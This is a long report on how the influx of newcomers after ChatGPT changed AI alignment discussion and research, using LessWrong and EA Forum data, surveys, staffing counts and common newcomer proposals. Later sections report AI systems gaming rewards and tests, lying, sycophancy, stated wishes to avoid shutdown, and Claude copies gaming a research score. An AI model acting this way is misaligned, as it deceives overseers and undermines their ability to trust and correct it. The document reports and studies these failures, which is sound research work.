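# How newcomers changed AI alignment discussion and research after ChatGPT

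## Alignment discussion before ChatGPT, and what a change in idea quality means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Until the early 2020s only a few hundred people worked on it, and much of their informal discussion took place on three websites. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many more people began to discuss alignment online, apply to training programmes and publish on AI safety. These newcomers may have brought new research problems and methods into the field, made its good work harder to find by adding weak work, or both. Deciding what would count as evidence for either effect takes some care.

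### The alignment problem

A designer has to state a goal in a form that a machine can use, such as a score to maximise, and the statement usually leaves something out. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to get a high score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never reached the finish line, but scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

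The program correctly did what the score rewarded, but the researchers had wanted something else. This is funny in a boat game, but people who work on alignment worry about the same gap in far more capable systems.

In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), Raemon, a member of the team that runs the discussion site LessWrong, answered the common suggestion that one could simply tell an AI in English what to do. Raemon wrote that nobody knew how to point an AI at doing anything in particular, and that a simple English sentence contains many hidden assumptions. Even then, Raemon did not think the matter entirely settled. Chatbots now carry out long written instructions, which badly weakens the first claim but does less to weaken the point about hidden assumptions.

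People also define the scope of the alignment problem differently. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* describes the aim as making extremely powerful AI systems conform to human values, which is a stricter standard than doing what a user intends. A system that faithfully helps a user commit a crime does what the user intends but does not conform to human values.

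### Where people discussed it in 2022

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006 about how to hold more accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved to the new site in 2009 and started it off with the Sequences, a long series of near-daily essays about evidence, bias, language and how human and artificial minds work. According to LessWrong's FAQ, his writing drew in people who cared about both reasoning and AI safety, which is how a site about human rationality became a main venue for alignment discussion.

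Moderators expect contributors to know the substance of the Sequences. This is a barrier because the site's core readings run to more than half a million words. Raemon acknowledged, though, that some people get by without them and pick up the norms as they go.

Karma, the score that readers' votes give to each post and comment, largely determines what a visitor sees. Users also have karma, which is the total earned by their posts and comments and sets the weight of their own votes. According to a LessWrong help page by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a user with no karma and 2 from a user with 1,000. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth 1 point from a new account, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000. Nine new accounts would therefore have to vote to cancel one strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma.

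The front page then ranks recent posts by the formula that the technology site Hacker News uses, which roughly divides a post's points by a power of its age. A new post with a modest score can rank above an older one with a high score, and a post that gets no early votes soon drops out of view.

This arrangement gives established users a good deal of control over what everyone else reads. The EA Forum weights votes in a similar way, and a post there, *Revisiting the karma system*, argues that a fairly small number of people can decide which discussions get attention, and that this worsens groupthink. It also says that karma inflates over time, with recent posts collecting more votes. Because of this inflation, a higher average score in 2024 than in 2021 would not show that the posts had improved.

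The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a smaller and stricter site for researchers. In its first three years, several hundred people contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Only about 50 to 100 members could post without review or promote other people's work to the site. The forum warned that even professional alignment researchers might not qualify. Everyone else could submit a piece for review, or publish on LessWrong and hope a member would promote it. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, so beginners and specialists often read the same page.

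The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it. *How to use the Forum (intro)* (Lizka, 2022) describes its purpose as discussing matters relevant to the movement and coordinating projects. Alignment posts there compete for space with posts on the movement's other causes.

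The profession behind these sites was very small. Estimates from 2022 of how many people worked full-time on technical AI safety ranged from about 100 to about 300. One gave a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 76 and 536. Perhaps another 100 people worked on policy and other non-technical questions. In a field this small, a few dozen capable newcomers could change what researchers worked on, and a few hundred poor posts could crowd their reading.

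Before ChatGPT, some insiders already thought the field was too uniform. In August 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company in London, opened an incubator named Refine for people who might start their own research agendas, meaning programmes of work built around one approach. Conjecture reasoned that beginners who learn from established researchers also absorb their way of seeing the problem. Five people took part. Conjecture then announced in *What I learned running Refine* that it planned no second cohort, partly because hitting the original target would have taken more effort. So even before ChatGPT, people in the field had found that variety is hard to produce on purpose.

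### The events that brought people in

Four events in as many months put AI, and then alignment, in front of a mass audience:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a considerably more capable model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
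- **29 March 2023:** TIME publishes an article in which Yudkowsky argues that a pause is not enough and that governments should shut down large AI training runs.

Within about a week of the TIME article, the LessWrong team announced heavier moderation. Raemon wrote that new users seemed to come to discuss AI and had no particular attachment to the site's standards of argument. According to Raemon, this shift had been going on for a few years and had become far more extreme in the previous few months. The TIME article also brought in people who wanted to tell the site's members that they were a doomsday cult. Raemon thought this was a fairly reasonable first impression for someone who had just discovered the discussion, but not a new contribution.

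Ruby, another member of the team, wrote in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) that some of the people suddenly posting had held accounts for a long time but had never written anything until the subject felt urgent. These long-time readers also count as newcomers if a newcomer is someone who first took part in alignment discussion or research after November 2022, though some of them presumably knew the Sequences thoroughly.

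Ruby's larger worry was that LessWrong's obscurity no longer filtered its newcomers. People had mostly found the site through neighbouring blogs or machine-learning research, which favoured those who would fit in, but now AI was in the news everywhere. In April 2023, Ruby presented this as a guess about the new arrivals.

### Dilution and diversification

Dilution means that the quality of the work readers or researchers encounter falls because a larger share of it is weak. Diversification means that effort spreads across more distinct problems and methods. Both can happen at once. Suppose a forum has 100 competent posts on three approaches to alignment. Newcomers then add 900 posts, of which 880 repeat old mistakes and 20 introduce five approaches that nobody had tried. The typical post is now much worse, but the forum covers eight approaches instead of three.

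In 1991 James March published a simulation in which members of an organisation learn from its shared beliefs, while those beliefs slowly absorb what the better-informed members know. When members conform too quickly, everyone ends up with the same beliefs, including the errors, and they can learn nothing more from each other. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Exploration and exploitation in organizational learning*, quotes March's suggestion that the growth of knowledge may depend on "an influx of the naive, and ignorant". Newcomers know less than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to duplicate what the organisation already believes.

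This is only partly reassuring. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, found that low levels of turnover help a group learn, and so does experimentation if it isn't excessive. March's newcomers also replace departing members one for one, whereas the people who came to LessWrong in 2023 added to those already there, and nothing limited the ratio of newcomers to existing members.

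A complaint about dilution can mean either that the average idea has got worse or that the field has lost its best work. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that an organisation looking for a breakthrough would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 that are merely good. In their model, each idea's quality is a random draw from a distribution, and the quality of the best selected idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how widely their quality varies, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad ones.

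In a hypothetical example, an established group writes 100 posts whose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of them will score about 75. Newcomers then add 900 posts with a mean of 40, and the overall average drops to 41. If the newcomers' posts vary as much as the old ones, the best post in the whole pool scores about 76, only about one point higher than before. If their posts vary more, with a standard deviation of 15, the best post scores about 88. The average is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot judge from it whether the influx was worth having.

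The calculation assumes that the posts are independent, so the gain depends heavily on how often newcomers repeat each other. If 900 newcomers make only a dozen distinct proposals between them, the field has received closer to 12 draws than 900, and most of the gain disappears.

Extra submissions can make the best existing post harder to find, even though they don't make it any worse. A reader who picks 100 posts at random from 1,000 has a one in ten chance of seeing the best one. Its author may also leave the site, or spend the week answering beginners. Readers who can tell good posts from bad will do better than chance, but Girotra and colleagues found that groups were poor judges of their own ideas, however the groups were organised. Their subjects were working on product ideas in a laboratory, though, and research communities have more time to judge ideas.

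### Submissions, reading and research

Idea quality can fall at one stage between submission and published research while holding steady at another. Submissions are everything people send in, including what moderators reject. Reading is what visitors see after moderators, votes and the ranking formula have filtered and sorted the submissions. Research is the projects that people carry out and publish.

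Ruby assumed that new users generally write worse posts than established ones, and set the site's goal as keeping or improving the range of quality that visitors experience when they read it. Bad submissions needn't harm readers if somebody catches them first. Readers can catch them by voting, but Ruby noted that by the time a dreadful post has a score of minus 20, several people have already wasted time on it. Moderators who screen everything in advance spare readers that time, but they will turn away some valuable people by mistake.

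The best evidence on how a large influx of new members affects reading comes from Reddit. Internet users call the fear that newcomers will make a community worse "Eternal September", after September 1993, when America Online gave all its customers access to the Usenet discussion groups and the disruption new students caused each September became permanent. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) tested this fear on ten Reddit communities that the site's administrators had added to the default list for new accounts. One of them grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over three million in a year.

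Across more than 45 million comments, average scores dropped by about a third of a point during the changeover and then rose above their old level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the communities' language did not become more like the rest of Reddit's. Members did concentrate on a smaller share of the posts, most strongly when a community was small.

This is a reason to be slower to assume that growth ruins a forum, but it doesn't settle the question for LessWrong. Lin and colleagues could not separate old members' votes from new ones', so newcomers who liked the content may have outvoted older members who didn't. Scores also rose in a similar community that never joined the default list, which suggests that part of the recovery was ordinary score inflation. And administrators tended to pick communities with broad appeal, while an alignment forum requires a lot of background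 reading. The crowding result may apply best to LessWrong, and it is a bad sign for diversification, since an unusual idea does little good if nobody reads it.

The two hypotheses make different predictions at each stage:

| Stage | Dilution predicts | Diversification predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Average quality falls; confused and repeated proposals take a larger share | More distinct problems and methods appear, even if most posts are weak |
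| Reading | Weak posts take up more of the front page and comment threads; experienced users get less from their visits | Readers meet approaches that were missing in 2022, and some of these earn serious attention |
| Research | A larger share of projects adds little; senior researchers lose time to weak work | Effort spreads over more agendas, and newcomers do much of the work on the added ones |

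Research matters most of these and is the hardest to interpret, because capable language models became available to almost anyone after November 2022 and gave established researchers, as well as newcomers, something new to experiment on. A veteran who dropped a theoretical project in 2023 to study chatbots changed the mix of topics just as a new arrival did. A count of papers by subject would not distinguish the two, so attributing a change in the field's research to newcomers requires knowing who did the work and when they entered the field.

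## How many people joined

The number of AI posts on LessWrong jumped in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In autumn 2022 the site's team counted the posts per month under each of its six core tags, which include AI, Rationality and World Modeling. During 2021 no tag covered more than 30 percent of the site's posts. When AI posts jumped the following April, the number of posts on most other topics stayed about the same. Before long, the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

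Since the other topics held steady, people were not giving up their old subjects to write about AI. Either new people had started writing or existing members were writing more, but a count of posts doesn't show which. The team also left out posts with negative karma, the ones readers liked least. AI's share was even larger among higher-scoring posts, but this is only weak evidence that the first wave wasn't mainly junk, because many of the voters had presumably also become interested in AI.

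### What happened in April 2022

The team thought that several things had contributed. In April Yudkowsky published an essay announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for his institute. He argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, but that people should still work to improve the odds slightly. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Also in April, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Recruitment projects such as Refine and the mentoring programme MATS had also started to bring people into full-time work.

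John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, guessed that the first essay could have been the main reason more than half of the people who took up alignment in the following twelve months did so. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late 2024 fundraising appeal by the organisation that runs LessWrong, quotes his comment. He based the guess on occasional conversations with new people, who often told him that they hadn't realised how dire things looked. It is probably too high for the field as a whole, because a researcher who posts on LessWrong will meet a lot of people who came in through LessWrong essays. Still, he thought the essay might have mattered more than the release of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and the TIME article, which all came within those twelve months.

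Money was also unusually easy to get. The EA Forum's reference entry *LessWrong* lists a little over $5 million in grants to LessWrong and Lightcone up to July 2022, about 40 percent of it from the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One participant in the LessWrong discussion that autumn said the big funders were willing to put huge amounts into alignment but were short of places to put it. Funders could pay people to leave other jobs and work on alignment, but that doesn't explain why so many of them started writing in one particular month.

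FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The collapse cut off a large source of funding and damaged the reputation of effective altruism, while ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Growth measured from the end of 2022 reflects both events.

ChatGPT explains none of the first jump. The people who started posting in the spring and summer of 2022 came before its release, too early to count as newcomers here. Comparing LessWrong in 2021 with LessWrong in 2023 would make ChatGPT's newcomers appear responsible for a change that was well under way when they arrived.

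### ChatGPT and the 2023 peak

A second rise came after ChatGPT. When the LessWrong team announced heavier moderation in April 2023, it reported that traffic had doubled in a year, according to Google Analytics. The team had checked the figures after noticing more new accounts and weaker submissions overall. Interest in AI was already rising when those twelve months began, at roughly the time of the jump in AI posts. In the weeks after GPT-4 came out, one user counted ten front-page posts about AI or existential risk and three about anything else.

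*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that many measures of activity peaked in 2023 and were lower in 2024. It attributes the spike largely to ChatGPT and two pieces by Yudkowsky, "List of Lethalities" and the TIME article, without trying to separate their effects. These causes may have depended on each other, since TIME would have had less reason to publish an article about shutting down AI if its readers had never used a chatbot.

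So it's hard to credit ChatGPT with more than the doubling by spring 2023, and GPT-4, the pause letter and the TIME article share the credit for that. ChatGPT's effect could have been larger if LessWrong would otherwise have shrunk, which is a real possibility because the EA Forum did. The Forum's monthly users peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 35 percent two years later. A general rush into alignment discussion should have brought some people to the Forum too, but it may have lost more people than it gained. Alignment is only one of the causes people discuss there, and some users may have left because of FTX, whose founder had been the effective altruism movement's most famous donor.

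The November 2022 peak is a bad baseline for comparison. In *moving on from the ea forum* (2026), the Forum's departing head describes a long decline in engagement after an "FTX bump", and says that drama drives engagement more than anything else and produces the worst comment sections. Some of the people on the Forum that month had probably come to read about a scandal. The team found that even technical changes it had been sure would help barely affected engagement. The decline stopped in 2025, while the Forum's staff fell from about five FTEs to two. In 2026 the team gave up growth as its goal for the Forum, and the departing head would prefer a smaller, healthier site to a bigger one that resembles the rest of the internet.

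### Record traffic in 2025

LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025, well after the rush that followed ChatGPT. Lightcone counted 4.2 million unique users, almost twice as many as the year before, and 22 million page views. Visits and page views both rose by about 65 percent.

If users nearly doubled and views rose by 65 percent, LessWrong had a little over 2 million users and about 13 million views in 2024. But at the end of that year, Lightcone put the site's yearly traffic at around 3 million users and 20 million views. The two sets of figures can't measure the same thing over the same period. Both come from fundraising appeals, which give an organisation some reason to pick its most flattering numbers. Traffic very likely rose in 2025, but the size of the increase depends on which baseline is right.

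Some of the new visitors came through chatbot recommendations. Lightcone says language models seem to direct hundreds to thousands of people to LessWrong every day as a good place to talk about AI. At 1,000 a day, this would be 365,000 visits a year, which could be a noticeable part of the growth but not most of it. Another likely source is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI that came out in April 2025. Lightcone built the scenario's website, which had about 5 million users that year.

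The number of "unique users" also doesn't exactly match the number of people. Someone who reads LessWrong on a phone and a laptop may count twice. Google Analytics filters out the automated visitors it recognises, but it can still count a program that behaves like an ordinary browser. Because AI agents now browse the web on people's behalf, the error from automated visits may well be larger than it was in 2022, but Lightcone's totals don't show how large it is.

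Most visitors never write anything. In 2024 Lightcone guessed that LessWrong had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users, by the standards that social networks use. That is between 0.1% and 1% of its 3 million yearly visitors. Readers who never post can still matter, because those with accounts can vote and some go on to work in the field without ever commenting.

Counting posts has a different problem, which is that a few prolific writers can make it look as if many people joined. In November 2025 Lightcone ran a residency called Inkhaven at its campus in Berkeley, where 41 writers each had to publish something every day. LessWrong received 748 posts that month, and Inkhaven's writers produced 212 of them, or 28 percent. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with about 28 for everyone else's.

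Submissions are an even worse measure of how many people joined. They more than tripled during 2025, and many broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

### The community surveys

Unlike traffic counts, surveys can record when people joined. A LessWrong user called Screwtape has run the site's unofficial census since the 2022 edition, which opened in January 2023. That edition received 186 responses, the next received 558, and the 2024 edition received 279. These totals depend mostly on publicity. Screwtape attributed the drop in 2024 to publicizing the census less during a busy December, and an earlier survey, in 2016, received 3,083 responses while the site was in decline. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists another census that opened in December 2025, but no results from it.

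In the 2024 census, a quarter of respondents had known the community for less than about two and a half years. ChatGPT was two years old at the time, so fewer than a quarter had found the community after ChatGPT's release. Only about one in ten had arrived within the past year. The typical respondent had been around for five years in both the 2023 and 2024 censuses. That figure would have risen to six if nobody had joined or left, so there was some turnover, but newcomers don't appear to have swamped the community.

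The kind of work people did hardly changed:

| | 2023 census | 2024 census |
|---|---|---|
| Works in or studies AI | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Works in or studies practical computing, such as programming | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Student | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Works for a non-profit | 6.6% | 9.8% |

In 2024, about 24 percent of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29 percent chose "sorta". Most respondents had some other job, even though the front page was mostly about AI.

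Census respondents also reported how they had found the site, and their answers bear on Ruby's guess in April 2023 that LessWrong's obscurity no longer filtered its newcomers. Of the roughly 40 newest arrivals in the 2024 census, 21 percent had come through Scott Alexander's blogs, which have been close to LessWrong for over a decade. Another 19 percent had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky finished in 2015, and 7 percent through search engines. People found the site in the same ways before ChatGPT.

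This isn't strong evidence against Ruby, because the census clearly doesn't reach everyone. A person who read the TIME article, made an account, posted one angry comment and left would never see a community questionnaire the following December. In 2024, 41 percent of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 27 percent had written a post good enough for the front page. Screwtape refused to believe that the 27 percent figure described LessWrong users in general. A third of respondents had never posted or commented, so the census does reach some silent readers, but only those attached enough to the site to answer a very long list of questions. It shows that the settled community had changed less than the front page had by the end of 2024, but not how many people passed through.

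### Full-time jobs in AI safety

Counts of forum users can miss people who work on alignment professionally but never post. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) measures the profession in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one. It estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs as of September 2025, up from McAleese's estimates of about 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical group includes policy researchers, government staff and campaigners.

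McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. He estimated the number of staff at each organisation from its website and, for non-technical organisations, also guessed what fraction of staff worked on AI safety. A colleague at MATS shared further data. The technical list included 70 organisations, three of which had closed.

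The number of technical FTEs doubled in three years, growing by about 26 percent a year. The overall total grew from 400 to 1,100 over the same period, or about 40 percent a year.

The curves McAleese fitted to his data rise more slowly, at 21 percent a year for technical FTEs and about 30 percent for non-technical ones, partly because they start in 2010 and include a decade of slow growth. The non-technical curve is a straight line that adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises, and 30 percent is only a rough average.

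The larger reason is probably that the 2025 list is broader than the 2022 estimate. The list gives a founding year and a single staff figure for each organisation, and those that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, compared with 300 and 100 in the original estimate. Hiring since 2022 accounts for some of the difference. But four well-established groups (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Ada Lovelace Institute) have 100 non-technical FTEs between them on the new list, as many as the 2022 estimate gave for the whole field.

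| | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | Yearly growth | Listed staff of organisations founded by 2022 | Yearly growth from that base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 386 | 16% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | 294 | 19% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 680 | 17% |

The last column is too low because it is calculated as if every older organisation already had its 2025 staff in 2022. Anthropic, for example, has grown a lot since then. McAleese seems to assume the same in his curves, as his tables have no staff figures for earlier years. The field's true growth rate is probably between 17 and 40 percent a year.

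McAleese's figures allow a rough test of whether growth sped up after ChatGPT. The model he fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and his new list has 604 at active organisations. The difference of 120 could reflect faster growth or wider coverage. The older organisations alone exceed the 2022 estimate by 86, and if most of that excess comes from wider coverage, then much of the 120 does too.

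The two lists include about 440 FTEs at organisations founded in 2023 or later, roughly 135 of them at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States. ChatGPT is a more plausible cause of this growth than of the April 2022 jump, because governments set up these bodies after AI had become a public issue. However, the EU's AI Office exists largely to apply a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021.

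Readers of the post pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, objected that by counting people at AI safety organisations, McAleese had missed many who do safety research in universities without using the label. He also thought the list left out some Chinese groups, and said his own centre had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 full-time-equivalent staff listed there worked on questions relevant to advanced AI. McAleese agreed that his figure was a stand-in for the size of the field. The count also stops in September 2025, so it leaves out more than a year of hiring.

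A headcount also doesn't show who took the jobs. If everyone employed in 2022 had stayed, people hired since then would hold 38 to 64 percent of the positions in 2025, depending on which 2022 figure is right. The share of newcomers among paid staff could be lower than this, because some of the people hired had been reading about alignment for years, or higher, because others replaced people who had left.

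Submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, far faster than even the highest of these growth rates. The number of people best able to judge a new alignment proposal was growing, but much more slowly than the number of proposals.

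## The proposals newcomers kept making

Nearly three months before ChatGPT came out, John Wentworth was already complaining that newcomers' ideas were too similar. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, posted on 9 September 2022 under the name johnswentworth, he guessed that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning first propose some way of training an AI to help align AI. He described the essay as highly subjective and tentative, and he hadn't counted anything. The people he had in mind also arrived before ChatGPT, so this report doesn't count them as newcomers. If the 2023 arrivals also repeated a few proposals, they were continuing an old pattern.

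Wentworth thought a person's first idea for alignment depended on their background. People who knew less of the standard arguments tended to suggest training the AI on human feedback, or fixing problems one by one until none were left. People with a taste for theory reinvented versions of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from their actions. Wentworth had started with that idea himself. He guessed that most newcomers need about five years to get from a first bad idea to plausibly useful work, so someone who took up alignment when ChatGPT came out would reach that point around late 2027.

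In spring 2023, LessWrong moderator Raemon reviewed several days of posts by new users and drafted a list of common failures in a comment on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Some newcomers proposed an AI that does nothing, and others an AI with a benign goal stated in English. Others argued that alignment was doomed, which Raemon didn't strongly disagree with but found poorly argued. Another user added two arguments that people on the site had spent hundreds of hours rebutting: that the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result, rules out general intelligence, and that anyone can simply unplug a dangerous computer.

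Raemon's list is better evidence about 2023 than Wentworth's, because Raemon was reading the posts as they came in. But neither list includes numbers, and both predate most of the theories that people developed in conversation with chatbots.

### Why repetition matters

Some people wanted funders to treat alignment like venture capital and back almost anyone who wanted to try. They argued that a few successes would make up for all the failures, and that nobody could pick the successes in advance. Wentworth replied that this only works if the bets are uncorrelated.

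Suppose 100 newcomers each have an idea with a 1 percent chance of working, and the ideas succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Now suppose 75 of the newcomers have the same idea. Their proposals all succeed or fail together, so the field has only 26 distinct ideas, and the chance of at least one success drops to 23 percent. A reviewer who scored the proposals one at a time would not notice this drop, because the average proposal is as good as before.

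The example assumes that the popular idea is no better than the rare ones, but people may well converge on an idea because it is the most promising. If the popular idea had a 20 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent. Repetition is also less wasteful when an idea needs a lot of work, since 75 people can try 75 versions of it.

The best source for a count of proposals is a contest run in early 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The center wanted ways to make an AI report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its standard example, a thief steals a diamond and tampers with the security camera so that the picture still shows the diamond in place. An AI might have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if its trainers see only the picture, they will reward it for answering that the diamond is safe.

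When the center announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies. It received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* reported that most of them took approaches the center had already considered, and that the center had underestimated how much they would converge. A few families of proposals covered about 90 percent of the total. In the list of prizewinners, 16 entries share one strategy, training the AI to give answers that are useful to a second AI, and 13 entries are spread across five other strategies.

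The center grouped proposals into families by the counterexamples that defeat them, so proposals in the same family tend to fail together. That correlation worsens the result of the arithmetic above. Still, several entries contained tricks or counterexamples new to the center, and it was happy enough with the quality to pay out $274,000.

Inexperience can't explain all of this convergence, because the prizewinners included Abram Demski and Victoria Krakovna, who had both worked on alignment for years. The center had also published its own strategies and counterexamples beforehand, and a tightly specified problem probably leads people to similar answers.

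### Train it on human feedback

People compare or rate an AI's answers, and its developers adjust it to produce answers that people rate more highly. This avoids the problem with the boat-racing game because nobody has to write down a scoring rule in advance. But raters can only reward what looks good to them, so the system may learn to please them when it should correct them.

Ethan Perez and three colleagues reported signs of this in their entry to a 2023 alignment contest, which Akash summarised in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023). They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. Larger models more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer. More training on human feedback led models to express stronger political views, on gun rights for example, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. A model's statement that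 it wants to stay on is weak evidence of how it would act, but its developers presumably hadn't meant to train it to make such statements.

Quintin Pope, commenting on Wentworth's essay, thought the alignment community dismissed such ideas too quickly. His extreme example was rewarding an AI for making its user smile. He accepted that this was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it had to fail. Wentworth answered that nobody in such a young field would prove such things either way. He said that when an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should drop it and leave one or two to keep looking.

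Hardly anyone in the industry gave up on training models with human feedback. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, so the product that brought so many newcomers to the subject relied on an idea Wentworth considered bad. The method clearly works well enough to make a chatbot useful. Wentworth's side doubts that it still works when people can't tell good answers from bad ones, and ChatGPT's success has little bearing on that.

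### Fix problems until none are left

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth accepts that this works in most fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, another essay from 2022, he argues that if it also works for alignment, people will probably survive anyway, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails. The most basic of these is a problem that nobody notices, because people can't fix what they don't know about.

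Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have since made a more careful version of this argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They had decades to correct their mistake, but a company that wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

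Although researchers have to get the last step right, they can still learn before they reach it. They can provoke deception in weak systems and see what reduces it, and they can often restate a problem to allow more trial and error. In the contest on latent knowledge, for example, people proposed a strategy, looked for a counterexample and tried again, without building a dangerous machine. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, asks whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. The reply is not very optimistic, and says that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

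AI companies work this way all the time. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, lists faults in earlier models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept finding ways to cheat on software tests. He still thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Wentworth's argument, however, is about faults that people miss, and people had noticed these.

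### Use AI to align AI

Wentworth said that three-quarters of newcomers from machine learning proposed using AI to help with alignment. In the many versions of this proposal, one AI might examine another's inner workings, look for flaws in its plans, or do alignment research itself. The idea is attractive in a field with a few hundred researchers because anyone with enough computers could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher.

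Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people who hand alignment research to an AI wouldn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell a real solution from a convincing fake. They also couldn't improve by trial and error, because they wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong. He compared them to the client in a comedy video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent, and can't be made to see that this is impossible. He advised learning more about alignment first, because even a partly informed client gets better results.

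A reviewer of the essay replied that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. Otherwise, the reviewer argued, even a person who solved alignment would fail to convince anyone. Leike gave the same reason for optimism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. But the reviewer also worried that a reckless company would ask its own AI about safety and then follow whatever reckless plan it suggested.

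By then the idea was official policy at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team meant to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, use it to solve the rest of the problem, and finish within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discusses the team at length. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

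Anthropic, where Leike went next, has come closer to carrying out the plan. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), it gave nine copies of its model Claude a research problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI teaches a stronger one. The weak AI stands in for humans supervising a machine smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the student ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

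Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks it hadn't been developed for, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on a full-size commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the copies tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer.

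Anthropic also found that the copies made much more progress when given different starting points. Without them, the copies all quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still did almost three times as well as the humans. Nine copies of one model are more likely to pursue the same ideas than 75 newcomers who have read the same blog posts, but even vague hints in different directions helped the copies a lot.

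In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude develop training methods against ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Claude beat the best human proposal on all seven faults they worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Claude could test and revise about 150 methods per fault, while the humans couldn't revise anything. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is.

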